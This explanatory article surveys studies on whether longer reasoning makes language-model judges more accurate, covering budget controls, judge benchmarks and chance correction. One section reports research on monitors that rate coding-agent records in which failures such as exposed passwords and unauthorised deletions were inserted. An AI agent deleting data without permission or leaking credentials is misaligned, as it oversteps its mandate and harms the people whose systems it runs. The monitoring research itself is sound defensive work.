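# Do larger thinking budgets improve AI judges as much as AI solvers?

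## What is a thinking budget, and how is a judge's accuracy measured?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before giving its answer. A thinking budget is the amount of working that a user or developer allows. Larger budgets cost more money and take longer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two reasoning models the company released for download, used over 20,000 tokens of working per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

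The same model can act as a solver, which answers a problem, or as a judge, which scores one or more answers to a problem or picks the best one. A verifier is a judge that only decides whether an answer, or one step in it, is correct. Developers rely on judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and human graders make mistakes on hard questions. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes judges that rank models, supply the reward signal for training new ones, and choose among a solver's candidate answers.

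Longer thinking has made solvers much better at mathematics. It is less clear whether judges benefit as much from the same number of tokens, since checking an answer might take less thought than finding one, or might require solving the problem again. Comparing the two requires knowing how a given budget affected the model and what score a judge would have got by guessing.

### Three ways to set a budget

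The most direct way to control a thinking budget is a token limit. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called budget forcing. The software counts thinking tokens and, at the limit, inserts the marker that ends the thinking section, so the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. Budget forcing can also make the model think longer. When the model tries to end its thinking early, the software blocks the marker and writes "Wait" instead. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the inserted "Wait", it rechecked the word and found three.

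Later work varies this method. With Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, the software stops the thinking at a threshold the user has chosen and inserts an instruction to answer now because time is short. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the models were not trained to answer from interrupted thinking, but became able to once they had learned to answer both with and without thinking. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) lengthens thinking in two ways. One procedure inserts "Wait" a fixed number of times without controlling the resulting length, and the other keeps adding "Wait" until the thinking reaches an exact token count.

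A thinking limit can either force the model to answer or cut it off before it does. Cutting it off, called truncation, mixes up two failures, not knowing the answer and not finishing. *ThinkBit* (2026), a study of model compression, separates them by testing Qwen3-1.7B on 500 competition mathematics problems. The uncompressed model solved 74.2% when forced to answer after 1,000 thinking tokens, 90.0% when forced after 16,000, and 90.2% with 32,000 tokens and no forcing. One compressed version solved 45.2% when forced at 16,000 tokens but only 40.6% with 32,000 and no forcing, presumably because some of its thinking never ended. Small models often fail to stop thinking. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B reasoning indefinitely on a fair share of prompts, until the evaluators imposed a cap of 32,000 tokens, which they call arbitrary.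 A judge that doesn't finish thinking gives no verdict, and a benchmark will usually count that as wrong.

Effort levels are a looser control. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to recognise three levels, and the user selects one by writing a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the standing instructions. A higher level makes the thinking longer on average, but not necessarily on every problem. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), which ran both gpt-oss models at all three levels, therefore recorded how many tokens each model used on each problem. Anthropic similarly describes the effort setting of its Claude models as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The same level name can also mean different things for different developers' models. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on company data, found that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat "medium" as "high", GLM 5.3 Flash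 treats both "low" and "medium" as "high", and Gemini 3.8 Flash treats "extra-high" as "high".

Even a token budget may not fix how much a model thinks. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that the budget is a target for the Claude models that accept one, and that they may stop well short of it. Claude 4.7 and later models don't accept fixed budgets. They use what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, in which the model determines on each request whether to think and for how long, and the user can only adjust the effort.

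The third control is a switch that turns thinking on or off in a hybrid model, which uses one set of weights for both modes. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains how the switch works in Qwen3. When thinking is off, the software places an empty thinking section at the start of the model's reply, and the model has learned to answer directly after it. The two largest Qwen3 hybrids learned this from a mixture of examples with and without thinking, and the smaller ones learned it by imitating the larger ones. Some models don't allow thinking to be fully turned off. Docker warns developers who use its agent software that older OpenAI reasoning models still produce hidden reasoning tokens when the budget is "none", and that these tokens count against the output limit. From GPT-5.6 onward, the setting does disable reasoning. Anthropic offers no off setting on several of its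 newest Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

Switching thinking off can give different results from setting a budget of zero tokens. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tests models on decisions about images, video and other media, compared the two. They are identical for the Qwen3.5 models because both settings produce the same prompt. For Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, the prompts differ by a line or a flag, and the zero budget was 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video than thinking switched off. For these models, the measured benefit of thinking would therefore be larger if the baseline were the zero budget.

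In *S1Arena-MM*, the model writes one thought of up to 2,048 tokens without knowing its budget, and the software then cuts that thought at intermediate budgets of 128 tokens, 256 tokens and so on. The 128-token condition therefore measures the model's accuracy given only the opening of a long thought. A model on low effort may plan a short thought from the start, and there is no reason to expect the same accuracy from both.

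Many studies have to mix controls because different models offer different ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) covers 14 models, using effort levels for GPT-5 and related models, token budgets for Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and up to twelve insertions of "Wait" for Qwen3. Comparing a model with itself across such settings is sound, but comparing the slope of accuracy against budget between models is much less reliable. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that when papers report accuracy against a single number called "budget", readers can't tell which procedure used it. The most important distinction is between sequential scaling, which uses extra tokens to extend one chain of reasoning, and parallel scaling, which uses them for several independent attempts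 and then combines the results, for instance by majority vote. Token limits, effort levels and the on-off switch are all sequential controls.

### What a judge sees

Judging tasks vary at least as much as budgets do. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer and scores it. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models (models that score answers, mainly for training), finds that benchmarks mostly use these two formats. Pointwise scores are easy to turn into a pairwise preference by comparing the scores of two answers. In step-level judging, the judge marks each step of a solution as right or wrong, or looks for the first mistake. This can begin before the solution is complete, which makes it useful for abandoning a bad approach early.

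Judging is also either reference-based, meaning the judge is shown the correct answer, or reference-free, meaning it is not. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes using both kinds in training. An older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored replies against a reference answer, while a separate reward model scored replies without one. Much of the work in reference-based judging is checking whether two answers match. A reference-free judge has to work out what is true, so one would expect extra thinking to matter most there.

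Some judging prompts fall between giving the judge a reference answer and giving it none. The Arena-Hard prompt, which Tan and colleagues use to compare models, instructs the judge to write its own answer to the question before it considers the candidates, and that answer serves as a reference. Even a model with no thinking mode therefore does some working before its verdict, so judges described as "no thinking" in experiments usually still reason.

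### JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench, a pairwise, reference-free benchmark, to test whether judges can recognise correct answers to hard questions. Older benchmarks mostly measured judges' agreement with human preferences, which may reward a confident style over a right answer when the material is difficult.

The researchers started with questions that had known answers and an automatic way to check replies. They had GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, answer each question several times, graded the replies, and threw out questions it always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining question, they paired one right reply with one wrong reply. They also had GPT-4o-mini check the grading and dropped replies where it disagreed with the automatic checker, because these disagreements nearly always came from formatting slips that would have given the judge an easy clue.

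The result is 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The knowledge pairs, eleven from each of 14 disciplines, come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions with up to ten options each. The reasoning and mathematics pairs come from LiveBench and the coding pairs from LiveCodeBench, which both add new problems so that models cannot have memorised them. Because both replies in a pair come from one model, they read alike. The right replies average 562 tokens and the wrong ones 561, which matters because language-model judges tend to favour longer answers.

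The design assumes that a model that struggles to answer a question correctly and consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The paper's evidence for this is suggestive but mixed. When the researchers rebuilt the benchmark with replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o, however, did slightly better on its own pairs (56.6%) than on Claude's (53.9%). Tan and colleagues attribute this to Claude's pairs being harder for all judges, which may well be right, but the evidence for the assumption then comes largely from one model. The results also provide little evidence about the solve-to-judge gap, which is how often a model misjudges answers to a problem it can solve.

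Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second). To account for it, the judge sees every pair twice, once in each order. It scores a point only if both verdicts are correct, or if one is correct and the other is a tie. Two ties count as wrong, as do two contradictory verdicts.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the older and broader RewardBench. Each item consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The model scores the two answers separately and is marked correct if the chosen answer gets the higher score, so random scoring would get 50%. The main sections cover ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning, where the rejected answer may be a program with a bug in it.

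Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that models score about 20 points lower on average on its successor, *RewardBench 2*. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are questions that real users asked chatbots and that no earlier benchmark included. Outside one special domain, every prompt comes with four answers, exactly one of them right, so guessing yields 25%.

| Domain | Prompts | What the judge has to detect | How the makers settled which answers are right |
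|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Invented or mistaken facts | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Breaches of an exact constraint, such as a ban on the letter u | Checking programs |
| Math | 183 | Errors in school and college mathematics, physics and chemistry | Majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | Wrongful compliance or wrongful refusal | Rubrics and human annotators |
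| Focus | 495 | Answers that drift away from the question | Wrong answers come from deliberately altered prompts |
| Ties | 102 | Any wrong answer among several right ones | Manual check |

Ties differs from the other domains because its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have many good answers. A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. The 25% guessing level has no clear meaning for this score. The overall figure is a plain average of the six domains, so Ties counts for a sixth of it. Because Ties has fewer questions than Focus, one Ties question weighs almost five times as much as one Focus question.

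Judges that write out their verdicts can either pick the best of the four answers or rate each answer separately. Malik and colleagues tried both and reported each model's better result. Other papers adapt the benchmark further. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, drops Ties and uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 prompts to develop its method. On the rest, it has judges pick the best of four shuffled answers. "RewardBench 2" scores from different papers may therefore measure rather different things.

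### Correcting for chance

Suppose a larger budget raises a judge's accuracy from 60% to 80% on two-choice questions, and a solver's from 20% to 60% on questions with open answers. The solver gains 40 points and the judge 20, so thinking appears to have helped the solver twice as much.

But the judge could never have scored much below 50%, since a coin would do as well, while a solver that guesses at an open question gets practically nothing. Chance-corrected accuracy puts both on one scale, where guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

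corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance accuracy is 0.5 for the judge, so its 60% becomes (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2 and its 80% becomes (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. Chance is 0 for the solver, so its 20% and 60% stay at 0.2 and 0.6, the same gain of 0.4 as the judge's.

If a judge recognises the right answer in some share of cases and guesses at random in the rest, the corrected score equals the share it recognises. Real judges don't fit this model exactly, and their corrected scores can fall below 0 when the wrong answers were chosen to look convincing. The correction also doesn't account for mislabelled items or for ceiling effects, where a score has little room left to rise.

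A return is the change in accuracy that a given increase in thinking tokens produces. To correct for chance, the raw gain is divided by (1 − chance), since the chance term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This doubles a gain on two-choice items, increases a gain on four-choice items (as in most of RewardBench 2) by a third, and leaves a gain on open questions unchanged. Saturation is the point beyond which more thinking tokens no longer raise accuracy measurably. It falls at the same budget with or without the correction, because the correction multiplies every gain within one test by the same factor.

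The chance score on JudgeBench depends on how a judge guesses. Tan and colleagues give it as 50%, which is right for a judge whose preferences are arbitrary but consistent, such as one that favours the answer with more commas. It chooses the same answer in both orders and is right half the time. A judge that flips a fresh coin for each order has to be right twice, which happens in 25% of pairs; in half the pairs it contradicts itself and gets no credit. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0. A small Mistral model with a bare prompt came close to this in the paper's appendix, choosing the first answer in 624 of 700 presentations and scoring 7.43%. Another small judge, JudgeLM-7B, contradicted itself on about 60% of pairs and scored 25.14%. That is almost exactly the score expected from independent coin flips, though Tan and colleagues describe it as far below random guessing.

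The choice of baseline changes conclusions. GPT-4o solved 54.57% of the JudgeBench questions itself and scored 56.57% as a judge. Tan and colleagues conclude from figures like these that a model's accuracy as a judge closely follows its accuracy as a solver. After correction for chance, the solver's score stays at about 0.5, with a small allowance for guessing on the multiple-choice questions. The judge's score falls to 0.13 if chance is 50% and to 0.42 if chance is 25%, below the solver's in both cases.

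The size of a gain also depends on the chance level. Corrected for chance, a ten-point rise on JudgeBench is a gain of 0.20 if the chance level is 50% and 0.13 if it is 25%. A thinking budget can also change how a judge guesses. If longer thinking only made a judge's guesses consistent across the two orders, its score could rise from 25% towards 50% without the judge getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers can check for this if a study also reports how often the two verdicts contradict each other.

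## How much does switching thinking on help a judge?

In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, as judges on JudgeBench using the same prompt. GPT-4o scored 56.57% and o1-preview scored 75.43%. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the two models were also trained differently and o1-preview may know more. The benchmark may also have disadvantaged GPT-4o, which wrote the answers being judged.

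Hybrid models allow a cleaner comparison, because both modes share the same weights, so a difference in accuracy can't come from a difference in knowledge. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The judges always chose between two answers, even on RewardBench 2, which normally offers four, so guessing yields 50% on every benchmark. The table gives the paper's overall accuracies, along with the gains and the share of errors removed, which are calculated from them.

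| Judge | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Gain in points | Chance-corrected gain | Net share of errors removed | Tokens, on relative to off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 8.3 | 0.17 | 28% | 19.1× |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 4.5 | 0.09 | 25% | 6.3× |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 5.7 | 0.11 | 32% | 6.4× |

These judges reasoned a little even with thinking off, because the prompt asked for "a short explanation" before the verdict. With thinking on, it asked for "an explanation", so the wording also differed slightly. Qwen3 can write a lot of reasoning in its visible reply when thinking is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens per problem on the AIME mathematics competition with thinking off and 11,394 with it on. The table therefore compares long thinking with a brief explanation, and the gain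 over a verdict with no explanation could well be larger.

### Mathematics and code gain the most

Zhang and colleagues plotted the change in accuracy for each domain against the ratio of tokens used. Mathematics and coding showed the largest gains relative to the tokens used. Accuracy improved little in safety and knowledge, and in some cases thinking made the judge less accurate. The paper doesn't include a table of values for these results.

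The overall averages therefore depend on each benchmark's mix of tasks. Mathematics and code make up 48% of the RewardBench pairs in the study, 26% of the JudgeBench pairs and 10% of the RewardBench 2 items. Half of the JudgeBench pairs test knowledge. A judge could gain a lot on one benchmark and little on another even if it uses its thinking equally well on both.

In one mathematics example from the paper, the problem is to find how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the answer is 8. With thinking off, the judge identified that one solution had miscounted the contribution of 49 but still chose it for its detailed explanations. With thinking on, it worked out the answer and chose the other solution. Thinking didn't help on an easier pair, where one answer attributed the colour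 of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, because the judge could already tell which was right. In other cases, the longer reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations and led to a wrong verdict.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, showing the judge every pair in both orders. Each cell in the table gives accuracy for one category with thinking off, then on. The bottom row is the unweighted average of the four categories.

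| Category | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% |
| Average | 51.9% → 62.0% | 67.6% → 77.9% | 79.1% → 89.7% |

The average gain is about 10 points at every model size, or 0.2 after correction for chance. In the table by Jayarao and colleagues, reasoning gained more than hard chat at all three sizes, although the difference at 4 billion parameters is tiny (19.0 points against 18.7). This contradicts their statement that hard chat consistently shows the largest gap between thinking on and thinking off. Safety gained almost nothing in the two smaller models.

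Qwen3-4B appears in both studies, and its gain on RewardBench here is more than twice its gain in Zhang and colleagues' results. The mix of tasks probably accounts for much of this gap. The studies also used different prompts and settings, so the gap doesn't measure anything about the model itself.

The pattern holds outside English. On a 20% sample of M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench covering 23 language settings, thinking raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%. Accuracy rose by 20.3 points on reasoning, 10.9 on hard chat and 4.4 on safety, but stayed at 94% on ordinary chat.

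### What the extra accuracy costs

Zhang and colleagues measured a sixfold increase in the tokens a judge generated when thinking was on. Jayarao and colleagues estimated that thinking less than doubled the computation, but they counted all the arithmetic involved, including what the model does to read the prompt. A judge's prompt contains a question and two complete answers, so reading it accounts for most of the computation when thinking is off, and that part doesn't grow when thinking is on.

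For Qwen3-4B, thinking multiplied total computation by 1.82 on average. Counting only the computation for writing the output, the increase was 3.6-fold on safety and 7.3-fold on reasoning, with the two chat categories in between. This is about what Zhang and colleagues found for the same model. (The paper's estimates for reading the prompt are identical for all three model sizes, which can't be right, so the ratios are more trustworthy than the absolute amounts.)

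The same study compared thinking with other ways of improving a non-thinking judge. The averages below are for Qwen3-4B on RewardBench, with compute shown relative to the plain non-thinking judge.

| Addition to the plain judge | Gain in points | Total computation |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 10.5 | 1.8× |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 | 1.4× |
| Written rubric for each type of item | 4.9 | 1.3× |
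| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 4.5 | 8.2× |
| Several verdicts, combined into one | 0.9 | 3.0× |

Putting worked examples in the prompt, known as few-shot prompting, took about four and a half times as much compute as thinking, because the model has to read seven more questions with two answers each. It improved the judge less than half as much. Taking several verdicts, a form of parallel scaling, helped very little here. Repeated sampling can remove random errors, but not errors the judge makes consistently, such as misreading a solution the same way each time.

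The reference answer helped more than the other additions and added little compute, not counting what Claude used to write it. A correct answer alone gave Qwen3-4B more than half the benefit of thinking, which suggests that much of what the model lacked was the solution to the problem. The exception was safety, where Qwen3-4B scored 95.3% with the rubric, well above its 87.7% with thinking. Jayarao and colleagues argue persuasively that safety labels follow a policy about what to refuse and how, and that the rubric spells out this policy. A judge that hasn't seen the policy can't learn what it says just by thinking longer.

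### Thinking makes verdicts more consistent

A judge should give the same verdict when something irrelevant changes. Jayarao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on 1,000 RewardBench items. In five tests, they swapped the order of the answers, claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them, attributed an answer to ChatGPT or a human expert, attached a demographic identity to an assistant, or added a remark about the assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter. In a sixth test, on items with checkable answers, they had another model pad the wrong answer. Across the six tests, the verdict stayed the same an average of about 85% of the time with thinking off and 91% with thinking on.

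Padding changed verdicts most often, with or without thinking, and thinking raised consistency under padding from 73.9% to 83.5%. When the order was swapped, thinking raised consistency from 83.4% to 91.3%. Thinking helped only slightly against claims about who wrote an answer (91.2% to 93.2%), and on hard chat these claims swayed the judge slightly more often with thinking than without it.

These results partly follow from the gain in accuracy, because a judge that gets nearly every item right will also give nearly the same verdicts under every disturbance. But steadier guessing can't explain the ten-point gain in accuracy, at least if accuracy is averaged over both orders, as the description implies. A judge that guesses would then score 50% however consistently it guessed.

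### Do larger judges gain less?

Zhang and colleagues report that larger judges have less room for improvement, since they make fewer errors without thinking. With thinking off, Qwen3-1.7B was wrong on 30% of items and Qwen3-8B on 18%. Thinking reduced the number of errors by between a quarter and a third at all three model sizes, with no clear trend by size. This suggests that larger judges use thinking about as well as smaller ones but gain less accuracy because they have fewer errors to correct.

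A small judge may also gain little from thinking, even when it has plenty of room to improve. Jayarao and colleagues' smallest model scored at or below chance on hard chat and safety, and thinking barely changed its scores. Some of its low scores come from verdicts it failed to give in the required format, and on reasoning items these failures rose from 7.5% to 13.9% with thinking on. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) also found that the smaller model gained less when models compared and ranked translations of English sentences into formal logic. Thinking made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B, and sometimes hurt it slightly, but added up to 6 points for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. Thinking seems to help most when a judge makes many mistakes on a task but is strong enough to catch them by working through the problem.

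The largest paired comparison for the strongest models is *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Apollo wanted judges that could read the records of AI coding agents and flag harmful behaviour. Its researchers took real coding sessions and had a language model insert failures, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions. Sixteen judges then rated the severity of 2,904 of these records from 1 to 10. Every judge rated the same records both with thinking off, or as low as the model allowed, and with thinking set to high.

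The main measure was Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the judge ranks the trajectories in the same order as the reference ratings and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With thinking off, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.69, GPT-5.4 Mini 0.72 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.67. Thinking added 0.06 to 0.09 for small models like these. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 already scored 0.89 without it. Opus 4.8 gained 0.012 from thinking, and its ratings moved closer to the reference by 0.12 points on the ten-point scale. GPT-5.5's ratings moved closer by only 0.05 points, for an extra $0.10 per trajectory. Thinking can't be switched off completely in two Gemini Pro models, so their measured gains are probably too low.

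The reference ratings limit what we can conclude from this result. Several language models produced them in a multi-stage process, using information about the inserted failure. Apollo Research adjusted the process until it matched the researchers' own views in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand, but warns that the ratings may still reflect the models' biases. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 agree with each other more closely (0.93) than any judge agrees with the reference ratings. If errors in those ratings explain this, the best judges may be near the highest achievable score, and a real improvement from thinking would barely change their scores.

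### Could a written rationale replace thinking?

Apollo Research suggests another reason why its strongest judges gained so little from thinking. Every judge had to write a detailed, structured justification, which may have substituted for thinking. This is plausible because a language model's later tokens depend on its earlier ones, and the judges typically stated their score only 60–80% of the way through the output, after most of the justification. But the small judges also wrote justifications and still benefited from thinking, so the explanation works only if strong models benefit more from writing the same kind of justification.

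Apollo Research also found that judges with longer justifications were no more accurate, and took this as a sign that structure matters more than length. This is weak evidence because it compares different models, whose abilities vary for many other reasons. A more direct test would be to remove the justification and measure whether thinking then helps.

Results from judges that write no justification fit Apollo Research's idea. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), judges output only a verdict and a probability. Switching thinking on raised GPT-5.6's accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1% on JudgeBench, removing more than half of its errors, and from 82.7% to 87.8% on a 300-item sample of RewardBench 2 with four answers per question. Corrected for chance, the gains are 0.17 and 0.07. The small Qwen3.5-4B, limited to about 4,000 thinking tokens, rose from 65.6% to 84.0% on JudgeBench and from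 72.3% to 85.0% on the RewardBench 2 sample. So even a frontier judge can gain a lot from thinking when it can't reason in its output.

But the tasks also differ. On JudgeBench, a judge has to pick the correct answer, and it can often do so by solving the problem itself. Rating the severity of a leaked password mostly means applying a rubric. In Subramanian's own results for LLMBar, a test of whether answers follow instructions, GPT-5.6 gained only 1.8 points from thinking, again without writing a justification. So the type of task could explain much of the contrast with Apollo Research's results.

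*Multi-Crit* (2025) comes closer to separating the two explanations. Its judges compared answers to questions about images, one criterion at a time, and had to write a detailed justification whether thinking was on or off. With thinking on, the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5, an open-weight model, gained 2.0 points on open-ended answers and 3.9 on answers to reasoning problems. The 38-billion-parameter version lost 0.3 and 1.6 points. It had room to improve, since its accuracy without thinking was only 65% and 71% on choices between two answers. This pattern would result if writing a justification already gave the judge the benefit of thinking, or if extra reasoning on this task didn't bring a strong judge any closer to human preferences.

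There is also some evidence against the idea that thinking helps judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges that were told to give a verdict with no explanation. On hard comparisons, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B contradicted themselves much more often, but a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, were as consistent as before or slightly more so. This suggests that explaining their verdicts did little for those few judges on hard comparisons. However, the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy, and on easy comparisons many strong judges were less consistent without an explanation.

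Apollo Research's suggestion remains a reasonable guess. None of these studies ran the experiment that would settle it, which is to test a frontier judge on the same items with thinking on and off, each with and without a written justification.

### Using thinking only where it helps

A developer could save money by switching thinking on selectively, since it changes few verdicts on easy items. In Jayarao and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B, both modes were right on 93% of ordinary chat items. On hard chat, the judge was right only with thinking on 22.5% of items and right only without it on 4.0%. A perfect selector would use fewer tokens than a judge that always thinks, by skipping thinking on ordinary chat items where it isn't needed, and would be more accurate, by avoiding the 4.0% loss on hard chat.

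Zhang and colleagues built RACER, a small neural network that takes a numerical summary of the question and the two answers and chooses whether the judge should think before judging starts. To train it, they had Qwen3 judge about 40,000 pairs in both modes and recorded which verdicts were right and how many tokens each took. Training maximises the share of right verdicts while keeping average token use within a limit, such as four times that of a judge that never thinks. It does this by applying a penalty for each token, which rises when the network exceeds the limit and falls when it is below it. The right choices for one set of questions may be wrong for another. For example, Qwen3-4B used 11.2 times as many tokens with thinking on as with it off on one training set, but 3.4 times as many on a set of safety questions. RACER therefore gives extra weight in training to cases where its choices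 turn out badly, and can also give extra weight to cases that use unusually many tokens.

With a budget of four, RACER reached 85.8% with Qwen3-4B, using 3.4 times as many tokens as never thinking. Always thinking scored 86.5% but used 6.3 times as many, so RACER saved nearly half the tokens and lost 0.7 points. Thinking on a random selection of items would have scored about 84.0% with the same number of tokens. With Qwen3-8B, RACER scored 90.0% at 3.9 times the tokens of never thinking, while always thinking scored 87.9% at 6.4 times. Qwen3-1.7B uses so many tokens to think that the budget covered only a small share of items, and RACER scored 72.2%, against 78.4% for always thinking. These comparisons combine separate tables in the paper and assume that both average the three benchmarks in the same way.

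The researchers also tried the simpler approach of asking the judge, with thinking off, whether it needed to think about each pair. It answered yes more than 99% of the time at all three sizes.

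## Does a judge keep improving as its budget grows?

Comparing a judge's accuracy with thinking on and off gives only two points, so it can't show whether accuracy would keep rising with more thinking. Showing that requires testing the same judge on the same items at several budgets. Few studies have done this, and most of them used effort levels rather than token limits, so the steps between budgets are uneven. The judges in these studies are general-purpose models prompted to judge, with no special training for it.

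### Finding mistakes in olympiad proofs

Some of the largest gains come from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well judges grade each step of a solution. The researchers took 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions, and kept 200 of them. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, built on an earlier mistake, or used a result without justifying it. They labelled 58% of the steps right.

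Because most steps are right, plain accuracy would flatter a judge that approves nearly everything. The researchers therefore report balanced F1. If A is the share of right steps that the judge accepts and R is the share of wrong steps that it rejects, then

balanced F1 = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

This score is the harmonic mean of A and R, which is closer to the smaller of the two than an ordinary average is. A judge that accepts 95% of right steps but rejects only 45% of wrong ones scores 61%, while the ordinary average would be 70%. A judge that accepts every step scores 0%, and one that flips a coin for each step scores 50%.

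Between low and high effort, gpt-oss-120b rose from 61.5% to 74.6% and gpt-oss-20b from 59.7% to 70.9%. GPT-5 improved by 12.3% in relative terms to reach 85.8%, so it must have started at about 76.4% and gained just over 9 points.

The judges differ mainly in how many mistakes they catch. Pandit and colleagues also report the ordinary average of A and R, so both shares can be calculated from the two summary scores. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b accepted about 95% of right steps and rejected about 62% of wrong ones. GPT-5 accepted about 94% and rejected about 79%. If gpt-oss-120b accepted right steps just as often at low effort, it rejected only about 46% of wrong ones, so the extra thinking let it catch about one more in every six mistakes.

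Balanced F1 can also rise because a judge becomes stricter, without getting any better at telling right steps from wrong ones. For example, a judge that goes from accepting 95% of right steps and rejecting 45% of wrong ones to accepting 80% and rejecting 60% gains 7 points, although the ordinary average of its two rates stays at 70%. Strictness can't explain all of gpt-oss-120b's improvement, however. It started at a balanced F1 of 61.5%, which is only possible if its ordinary average was 72.2% or lower, and at high effort that average was 78.1%. So at least 5.9 points of its improvement came from getting better at telling right steps from wrong ones. The same calculation gives at least 4 points for gpt-oss-20b and 5 for GPT-5.

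More thinking also helped a judge that checked AI-written clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The researchers had chosen the judge's prompt by testing candidates with no thinking and a limit of 1,024 tokens, so a prompt could ask for checks that the judge had no room to carry out. They then ran the same prompt at high effort with a limit of 12,000 tokens. The score on 151 held-out pairs rose from 0.546 to 0.669, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.059 to 0.189. This is another comparison of only two settings, but it shows that testing a judge without thinking can understate how well it would do with the same prompt and more thinking.

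*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that higher effort generally improved the results of judges that review the work of computer-using agents on most measures. Raising the effort of a smaller model often gave better results than running a larger model at lower effort, and cost less.

### Judges that stop improving

*PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested judges on questions about video collections lasting about 100 hours each. Each of the 630 items has two long answers that differ in visual details that the transcript doesn't reveal, such as a colour or a gesture. No judge could take in a whole collection, so a search system picked short clips that seemed relevant to the question, and the judge received 128 frames from them. Islam and Song ran one small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at four effort levels.

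| Effort | Accuracy | Chance-corrected accuracy | Output tokens | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 51.7% | 0.03 | 364 | $8.26 |
| Low | 59.2% | 0.18 | 1,035 | $8.79 |
| Medium | 59.5% | 0.19 | 1,447 | $9.11 |
| High | 59.7% | 0.19 | 1,948 | $9.50 |

At minimal effort, the model was barely better than chance. Almost all of its improvement came from the first 700 or so extra tokens. Between low and high effort, output slightly less than doubled, according to Islam and Song's own figures. They write that it more than quintupled, but that increase is from minimal to high. The range over which the model barely improved is therefore fairly narrow, and a judge given 10,000 tokens might behave differently.

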